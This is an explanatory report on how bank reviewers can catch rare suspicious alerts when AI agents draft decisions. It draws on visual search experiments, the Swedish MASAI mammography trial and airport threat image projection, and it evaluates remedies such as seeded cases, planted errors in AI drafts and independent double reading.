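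Two other banks, BMO and Amalgamated Bank, were still in early development with an anti-money-laundering agent from the financial technology company FIS in May 2026, according to the trade site Security Point Break (2026). FIS planned to offer the agent more widely in the second half of the year.

Taylor (2026), in *From Automation to Intelligence*, writes for Verafin that many customers come to trust agents to decide lower-risk alerts automatically, which then "feels no different than tuning a traditional monitoring system". The comparison is partly right, because a bank that raises an alert threshold also leaves more activity without human review. An automatic closure leads to the same total misses as a "no concern" draft that reviewers approve unread, so the example's 118 and 185 misses apply to both.

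Bretton AI describes a customer, a fast-growing financial technology firm, whose agent now decides routine first-line alerts. Escalations to senior analysts fell by about 95 percent. If the alerts stayed similar and more than one in 20 of the earlier escalations were true positives, the firm now misses some true positives that it would have escalated before. About one in six of the escalations by the reviewer in the first section was a true positive. The drop could equally mean that the firm's staff escalated far too much before or that the agent now closes too much.

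In a 2026 survey, the compliance company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. According to American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, 34 percent chose automation bias, ahead of misaligned incentives (27 percent), a skills gap (21 percent) and staff using AI tools without approval (17 percent).

The survey measures concern, not how often reviewers wrongly defer to AI. Respondents had to pick one risk, although several can occur together. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer pointed out that people with an incentive to work fast will probably defer to the AI, so some respondents who chose incentives may have been worried about the same problem as those who chose automation bias.

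Patrick Hall, an AI specialist at George Washington University's business school, told American Banker that people "aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error". In the example, one draft in 153 is wrong, which is far more common, but a reviewer who handles 42 alerts a day would still see a wrong draft only about every four days. Hall also expects companies to remove human reviewers over time because paying for both people and agents is expensive.

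### AI in Swedish breast screening

The best field evidence that AI can help people find rare targets comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. MASAI was the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening with reported results when its final analysis appeared in January 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

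In the study by Lång and colleagues, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each level. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the others. The radiologists could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 or more, they read the images first without marks and then with marks on suspicious areas. They were also told to call back women in the riskiest 1 percent unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

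This resembles the sorted queue in the example. Earlier studies of the same AI version found that mammograms with the top score contained 87 to 90 percent of the cancers that readers found and 45 percent of interval cancers. Combined with the cancer rates under ordinary screening, these figures imply a cancer prevalence of about 5 percent in the top tenth and less than 0.2 percent in the rest.

| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
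|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The figures for cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis of the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes that analysis and reports a 44 percent fall in the number of readings. The other figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Radiologists using AI found a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms, which they couldn't have done just by using a more lenient criterion.

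The evidence for fewer misses is weaker than the evidence for more detections. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, which could easily be due to chance. The ratio of the interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Some of the additional cancers might have been found at the next screening anyway, or might never have caused harm. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

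For a bank, the most important difference is that a radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores. MASAI therefore supports sorting alerts and giving the riskiest ones more attention, but not closing low-risk alerts unread. The comparison was also demanding because ordinary screening used two readers, who detect 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader does, according to a meta-analysis cited by Lång and colleagues. Most banks would compare an agent with a single first reviewer.

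The result is compatible with the experiments in which people missed more of the cancers that an aid failed to mark, because Gommers and colleagues compared total detection. Radiologists may have missed more of the low-scoring cancers but found an even larger number of additional cancers among the rest. The AI had also learned from biopsy results, including cancers that earlier readers had missed. An agent that learns from analysts' decisions has no comparable way to identify which closed alerts were true positives.

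Other research supports sorting, though with less certainty. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, by Roy, Sossavi and Molière, concludes that using AI to sort mammograms halves radiologists' workload without reducing detection. Replacing the second reader with AI may save less work, because someone has to settle the disagreements. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modeled two ways of sorting. One would have saved 44 percent of the work but missed one cancer that ordinary double reading found, while the other would have saved 37 percent and missed none. An English trial that began in November 2026 will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

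AI help has a weaker record with written cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* identified only one randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, an older language model. Doctors with access scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 92 percent, so the doctors with access evidently made little use of its better advice. Alert reviewers also reason from written files, and even an accurate agent might therefore reduce misses less than the mammography results suggest.

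## What helps reviewers catch rare true positives?

A bank can try to make reviewers more willing to escalate, help them tell suspicious files from harmless ones, or change which files they see. The best-supported remedy is to mix known true positives into the queue. In laboratory search experiments, this raised detection but sometimes also raised false alarms, and it didn't help people find kinds of target that were missing from the planted cases. None of the experiments below tested alert reviewers, so a bank that adopts any of these remedies should treat it as a trial and measure the results.

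### Seven attempts in 2007

Two years after first reporting the low-prevalence effect, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the search task. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists most of them: having two people search together, making searchers answer more slowly, including several targets in some displays, mixing common targets with rare ones, and interrupting the search with bursts, which are short periods with many targets. It reports that only bursts raised the detection of rare targets, and that they also raised false alarms.

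Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe the same experiments slightly more favorably. Common targets also helped if they belonged to the same category as the rare one. People found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but a water bottle in 44 percent of displays didn't help them find a gun that appeared in 1 percent.

In the burst experiment, people searched 1,000 simulated bags without feedback, 2 percent of which contained a target. Wolfe and colleagues inserted 10 bursts of 40 bags, in which half the bags contained a target and people were told after each bag whether they were right. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones. Their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, so the bursts worked by making them more willing to report a target.

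The bursts took up 400 of the 1,400 searches and contained 200 additional targets, which is a lot of extra work to find 20 rare ones. At the same ratio, a reviewer who handles 42 files a day would have 12 practice files among them.

Bursts have also helped professionals. Chen and Howe cite studies of specialists who read cervical cancer tests and of newly trained airport screeners, and in both groups d′ rose along with the willingness to report a target. The screeners still detected threats better after threats became rare again, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, though practice may explain part of that. Chen and Howe say the effect wears off within a few dozen trials, which is about a day's work for an alert reviewer. An annual training course full of true positives would therefore probably do little for the rest of the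 year.

Misleading people about their mistakes has a similar effect. Schwark and colleagues told searchers that they had missed a target on 20 percent of the displays they had correctly called empty. The searchers then found more targets and raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to call mammograms abnormal. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivation helped too. But a bank could hardly give its reviewers false feedback about real customers, and reviewers would stop believing the feedback once they found out.

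Accurate feedback on routine alert closures could lead reviewers to miss more true positives, since feedback after every answer made people in search experiments less willing to report a target. Weatherford and colleagues concluded from their work on identity documents that feedback does not remedy the low-prevalence effect. Feedback about known true positives is more promising, because reviewers learn of misses they would otherwise never hear about.

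### False weapons in real bags

Airports already give this kind of feedback through a system called threat image projection. The software inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray of a traveler's bag, and if the screener flags the bag, they see a message that the threat was not real. Many countries require the system, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

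Becker and colleagues cite research on a system that shows airport screeners inserted pictures of false threats. Detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that didn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. These results are encouraging, but the airports may have differed in other ways, and screeners may partly have learned to recognize the inserted pictures. Performance data from the system are classified, so outsiders have difficulty establishing how often false threats should appear or how much they should vary.

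In Becker and colleagues' first controlled test of the idea, 102 students searched for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of 250 ordinary displays, on which students got no feedback. One version of the task added 50 displays that all contained a T and were followed by feedback. About half of the students saw these scattered among the ordinary displays, and the rest saw them in a single burst. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when the extra ones were added, in either arrangement, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. Scattering the extra displays worked as well as grouping them, which suits a bank because reviewers wouldn't have to leave the queue for training.

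In the second experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, students became better at finding that kind but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at items that resembled the target they had seen most often in the planted displays, which may explain the result. They didn't look at more items before giving up.

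A bank that seeds its queue only with cash deposits just under the reporting limit should therefore expect reviewers to get better at spotting those deposits, and perhaps nothing else. Becker and colleagues chose letters with no features in common, so the benefit might spread further among laundering schemes that share some warning signs, but this has yet to be tested.

The fourth experiment compared planted targets with and without feedback. Detection of the more frequently planted target rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent overall, and the benefit did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the students were apparently responding mainly to how common targets seemed. Feedback still has practical value, because students without it missed about 30 percent of the planted targets and never learned that those targets had been there.

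FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon*, a trade-press report, provides much weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In the video surveillance simulation it describes, people missed about 45 percent of threats when two occurred in two hours and 25 percent when 25 occurred in the same time.

### Do seeded cases improve judgment?

Becker's experiments produced so few false alarms that the experiments couldn't have revealed much of a shift in the criterion. Chen and Howe used harder images and a tougher comparison, asking whether a screening service should use its second reader's time for planted targets instead of second readings. In one arrangement, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image and the time saved went to extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent.

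The planted images probably raised the hit rate when the targets were letters, but the evidence that they improved sensitivity (d′) was weak. The hit rate probably also rose when the targets were blurry disks that imitated tumors, but the false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20 percent, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

The design may have overstated the rise in false alarms. When the single reader flagged an image, up to two further people checked it, and a false alarm stood if either of them agreed. With two readers, only one further person decided. The participants were also mostly students, and each experiment had only 34. Still, the contrast between letters and blurry disks makes sense. Looking more carefully helps if people can recognize a target once they look at it. But when targets resemble harmless items, as they do in most alert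 files, people who expect more targets will also see more that aren't there.

A bank might accept that trade. Take the stricter reviewer from the first section, who has a d′ of 1.68 and misses 40 percent of true positives. Suppose seeded cases raise the apparent prevalence from 5 to 10 percent and the reviewer adjusts fully. By the earlier formula, β falls from 19 to 9 if the costs stay the same, which lowers the criterion by

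ln(19/9) / 1.68 ≈ 0.44

Among 1,000 ordinary alerts, this reviewer would then catch about 8 more of the 50 true positives and escalate about 80 more harmless alerts. That change is worthwhile if a miss is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. It would be harmful at a bank whose reviewers already escalate too much, so a bank should find out whether its reviewers escalate too much or too little before it uses seeding to change their behavior.

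### How to build a seeded file

The most obvious material for tests is old cases that investigators escalated and reported. The bank would change names, dates and amounts. Two experienced investigators who don't know the outcome could check that a first reviewer could have recognized the problem from the file alone. This would exclude cases that looked suspicious only after the police called, which would not test reviewers fairly.

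Old cases include only schemes that someone caught, so they leave out the ones the bank most needs its reviewers to learn. The bank could add cases that it first closed and later regretted closing, or build new ones by placing a suspicious pattern in the history of a harmless customer. Kunar did something similar by copying cancers onto healthy mammograms. Building cases lets the bank control how obvious the pattern is, but a clumsy copy would stand out. For example, a salaried customer who receives three large transfers from abroad but never spends any of the money would look invented.

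Realism also depends on the systems around the file. A reviewer who searches for the customer online or opens another database should find nothing that gives the test away. The bank must intercept an escalated seeded case before anyone files a report on it, and keep the decision out of the data used to train its software. Some seeded files should be harmless, so that reviewers can't treat an odd format as a reason to escalate and the bank can measure false alarms as well as misses.

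The program itself does not need to be secret. Chen and Howe thought they could not deceive professional radiologists, so they told participants that they had added targets to make targets seem more common. The participants' criterion still shifted.

The number of seeded cases a bank needs depends on whether it wants to measure reviewers' performance or change it. The table assumes that a reviewer handles 42 files a day at ten minutes each, that 5 percent of unseeded files are true positives, and that all seeded cases are true positives. About 80 seeded cases per reviewer would reliably distinguish someone who misses 20 percent of true positives from someone who misses 40 percent. Making the same distinction by rechecking closed files would take about 3,000 files per reviewer.

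| Share of files seeded | Apparent prevalence | Time per day | Working days to reach 80 seeded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 4 minutes | 190 |
| 5% | 10% | 21 minutes | 38 |
| 20% | 24% | 84 minutes | 10 |

In Becker's first experiment, one display in six was planted, which is close to the share in the bottom row of the table. A bank is unlikely to give up a fifth of its reviewers' time. A planted share of one percent is enough for an annual measurement but would hardly change what reviewers expect. Five percent looks like a reasonable starting point, although no experiment has tested that level on written files.

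### Planted errors in AI drafts

A seeded case can also test whether reviewers check an AI agent's work. The bank attaches a wrong "no concern" draft to a known true positive and sees whether the reviewer approves it. According to American Banker, consultant Leigh Coney suggests that companies periodically insert errors into AI outputs, track who notices, and share the results anonymously with the whole team. Coney also suggests that reviewers state how confident they are before and after checking. High confidence with low accuracy would show that they trust the system too much.

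American Banker reports no test of these proposals, but the search experiments give some reason to expect a benefit. In the previous section's example, a reviewer sees a wrong "no concern" draft only about once every four days. Adding one planted error for every 50 ordinary drafts would raise that to about once a day.

The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones. If every planted draft misstates a number, reviewers will probably learn to check numbers and continue to approve drafts that leave out a suspicious transfer. The bank would need drafts with omissions, drafts with false statements, and drafts that list the right warning signs but draw the wrong conclusion. It could collect examples by running its agent on old true positives and keeping the drafts that wrongly proposed closing the alert.

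Coney's other suggestions include rotating reviews among teams, naming a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for mistakes, and bringing in outside experts. Rotation could help with customers whom a team has cleared many times, because a new reviewer has no earlier decision to defend. A single skeptic could not replace the other reviewers' judgment, because there is only one wrong draft every four days and a week of checking would turn up one or two at most.

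### Judge first, then read the draft

A bank can also choose when to show the reviewer the draft. Kunar tested this with students who searched mammograms, 10 percent of which contained a cancer. An aid drew a red box around a suspicious area. Of every 100 cancers, it boxed 60 correctly, put the box in the wrong place for 20 and drew no box for 20.

In the first experiment, students either saw the aid's result with the image or answered first and then chose whether to consult the aid. When they had the choice, they consulted it on only 34 percent of images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. They missed more cancers with the optional aid than when they saw its result at once (32 percent compared with 26), but had a lower false alarm rate (17 percent compared with 30).

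In the second experiment, students gave an answer first, then always saw the aid's result before confirming or changing their answer. They missed 21 percent of cancers, compared with 29 percent when they saw the result right away. False alarms did not differ significantly. Kunar recommends this order as the default for clinics.

However, the improvement came from cancers for which the aid had boxed the wrong area. There was no significant difference when the aid drew no box, which is the closest equivalent to a wrong "no concern" draft. When the box was right, students who had answered first missed more cancers (11 percent compared with 6 percent), perhaps because they stuck to their first answer.

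Even the improvement with misplaced boxes may not mean that students found the cancer. Their second look took about half a second on average, less than half as long as the first. Kunar suggests that students took the box as a sign that they had overlooked something and changed their answer to "present". The changed answer counted as a hit because they didn't have to point to the cancer. A "no concern" draft doesn't prompt a reviewer to reconsider in this way.

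There are other reasons to ask for a first judgment. In the studies of tumor cells and of West Point cadets described earlier, people answered before they saw the AI's advice and seldom gave up a correct answer. A reviewer who has already written "unexplained transfers from two new counterparties" can also compare that note with the draft and easily notice if the draft doesn't mention those transfers.

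In practice, the reviewer would read the file, record "close" or "escalate" with the strongest reason for suspicion, and only then open the draft. A second person could review any change from "escalate" to "close". The bank would also learn how often reviewers decide against escalating after reading the draft, which it can't learn if they see the draft first. Making the draft optional would help less than it seems to, since the students in Kunar's study mostly ignored the aid, even when it could have helped them.

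Asking reviewers to judge every file before they see the agent's draft would use up most of the time the agent was supposed to save. Reading all 7,650 files in the sorted queue's "no concern" pile would take 1,275 hours at ten minutes each. A bank could instead ask for a first judgment on a random tenth of them, which would take about 128 hours. That tenth would contain only about five true positives, too few to measure how often reviewers miss them, so the bank should add seeded cases. Reviewers who know a draft is coming might also read less carefully the first time, as people did in the eye-tracking study of an aid that checked images afterwards.

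A two-step decision may not be enough. Becker and colleagues describe experiments in which people had to pick the item that looked most like the target, whether or not a target was there. This removed the low-prevalence effect, but the effect came back when people then had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. A form that makes reviewers name the most suspicious transaction in each file could ensure that they look for it but still leave them too ready to explain it away.

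### What the check leaves on record

US rules give banks little guidance on how thorough a human check should be. FinCEN's October 2025 answers cover suspicious activity reports in general and don't specifically address AI drafts. They don't require banks to record a decision against filing, so a reviewer could approve a "no concern" draft without leaving any evidence that anyone opened the file.

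The bank's own procedures matter more, because examiners judge decisions not to file largely by whether the bank followed them. If those procedures require reviewers to record a first judgment before seeing the draft, an examiner can check whether they did. A check that reviewers click through would affect every draft, so it could also become the kind of systematic failure that FinCEN's proposed rule targets. Time-stamped first judgments and results on seeded cases would help a bank show that its check works, even where no rule requires them.

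### Drafts only for suspicious alerts

The agent could also write drafts only for alerts it classifies as suspicious. In Patterson and Kunar's experiment, students missed fewer cancers when a message appeared only on images the aid had flagged. The change is easy to make because the bank only has to hide some of the agent's output.

The lack of a warning can still reassure people, though, as the absence of a box seemed to do in one of the 2017 mammogram experiments. A reviewer who knows that the agent has read every file will treat it as a mild "no concern". The bank would also have to pay reviewers to write their own reasons for closing most alerts.

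As a compromise, the agent could gather the records and list the transactions without proposing a decision. The reviewer would save research time and still have to come up with the innocent explanation. But an incomplete list could mislead as easily as a draft could, so the agent should show which records it searched.

### Two readers

If two people read each alert independently and either can escalate it, they lose a true positive only if both miss it. Two reviewers who each miss 20 percent would together miss 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2) if their mistakes are unrelated. If each escalates 20 percent of harmless alerts, together they would escalate 36 percent. A single reviewer with the same d′ who was lenient enough to escalate 36 percent of harmless alerts would miss about 9 percent of true positives. Independent double reading therefore misses fewer true positives than leniency does at the same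 rate of false escalations, but it takes twice as many hours.

The calculation is optimistic because people tend to miss the same targets. Chen and Howe report that when one searcher missed a target in the 2007 experiments, the other often did too. Kunar cites a later mammogram experiment with better results. Pairs who searched together in the same room became more sensitive, while pairs who searched separately shifted less toward a strict criterion. Ordinary breast screening also finds somewhat more cancers with two readers than with one.

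The second reader should see neither the first decision nor the draft, because otherwise the second review isn't independent. The rule for disagreements matters just as much. If both reviewers must agree before an alert goes further, the two in the example would miss 36 percent of true positives, almost twice as many as either alone. A bank that can't review every alert twice could do so for customers with several earlier closures, where reviewers are most likely to have a habit of accepting the same explanation.

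### Choosing people who search well

Some people are far better at finding rare targets than others. In an experiment by Schwark and colleagues with 40 people, three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker asked whether short tests could identify good searchers in advance. They had 141 students take a series of tests and search for a T among Ls, with a T present in 10 percent of trials. Five measures together explained more than half of the variation in the students' accuracy: visual working memory, the ability to sustain attention, control over where attention goes, introversion, and accuracy in the same search when targets were common.

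The last was by far the most useful. Its correlation with accuracy at low prevalence was 0.67, so it alone could explain about 45 percent of the variation, while none of the others had a correlation above 0.3. The equivalent for a bank is a test with sample alert files, half of them true positives. This would need far fewer files than a test at realistic prevalence, and it would be much easier to justify to job applicants than a test of memory for colored squares.

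Students who found more rare targets also took longer to answer "absent". The correlation was 0.79, stronger than for any of the tests. A bank that rewards reviewers for clearing many alerts could therefore drive away the people best at catching true positives.

The tests might predict less well for new people, because Peltier and Becker explored many possible predictors in one group of students. Searching for letters also differs greatly from judging whether a restaurant's takings make sense. The correct answers for the sample files would need to depend on what a reviewer can see, not on what a court later decided. Selecting reviewers takes little effort once the test exists, but it helps only as fast as the bank hires or reassigns people.

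### Fewer, better alerts

All of these remedies leave a queue in which most alerts are harmless. Better alert rules would make true positives a larger share of alerts, as OCBC's machine-learning model did. If the rules use new information, the bank can remove harmless alerts and lose few true positives, whereas only raising a threshold removes the weakest alerts along with any true positives among them.

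Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, 500 of them true positives, and its reviewers miss 30 percent of those, or 150. The bank then raises a threshold to remove the weaker half of the alerts, which contains 50 true positives. Prevalence among the remaining alerts rises from 5 to 9 percent. If the miss rate changes with prevalence as it did in the first tool-search experiment, it falls to about 26 percent, and reviewers miss about 119 of the remaining 450 true positives. Including the 50 removed, the bank misses about 169, up from 150. The higher threshold would reduce the total only if it removed fewer than about 25 true positives.

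The higher threshold also frees more than 800 hours, which is enough for a second person to read every remaining alert. The second reading would only have to cut the miss rate from 26 to 22 percent for the bank to break even. If the bank used the time to cut staff instead, it would save money but miss more launderers.

A weak alert can also matter later. If a higher threshold had suppressed half of NatWest's ten alerts about Fowler Oldfield, each remaining one would have looked more like an isolated event. A bank that narrows its rules could keep the suppressed alerts on file and show them to the reviewer when a stronger one arrives. It should also regularly investigate a random sample of the suppressed alerts, because reviewers can't report misses among alerts they never see.
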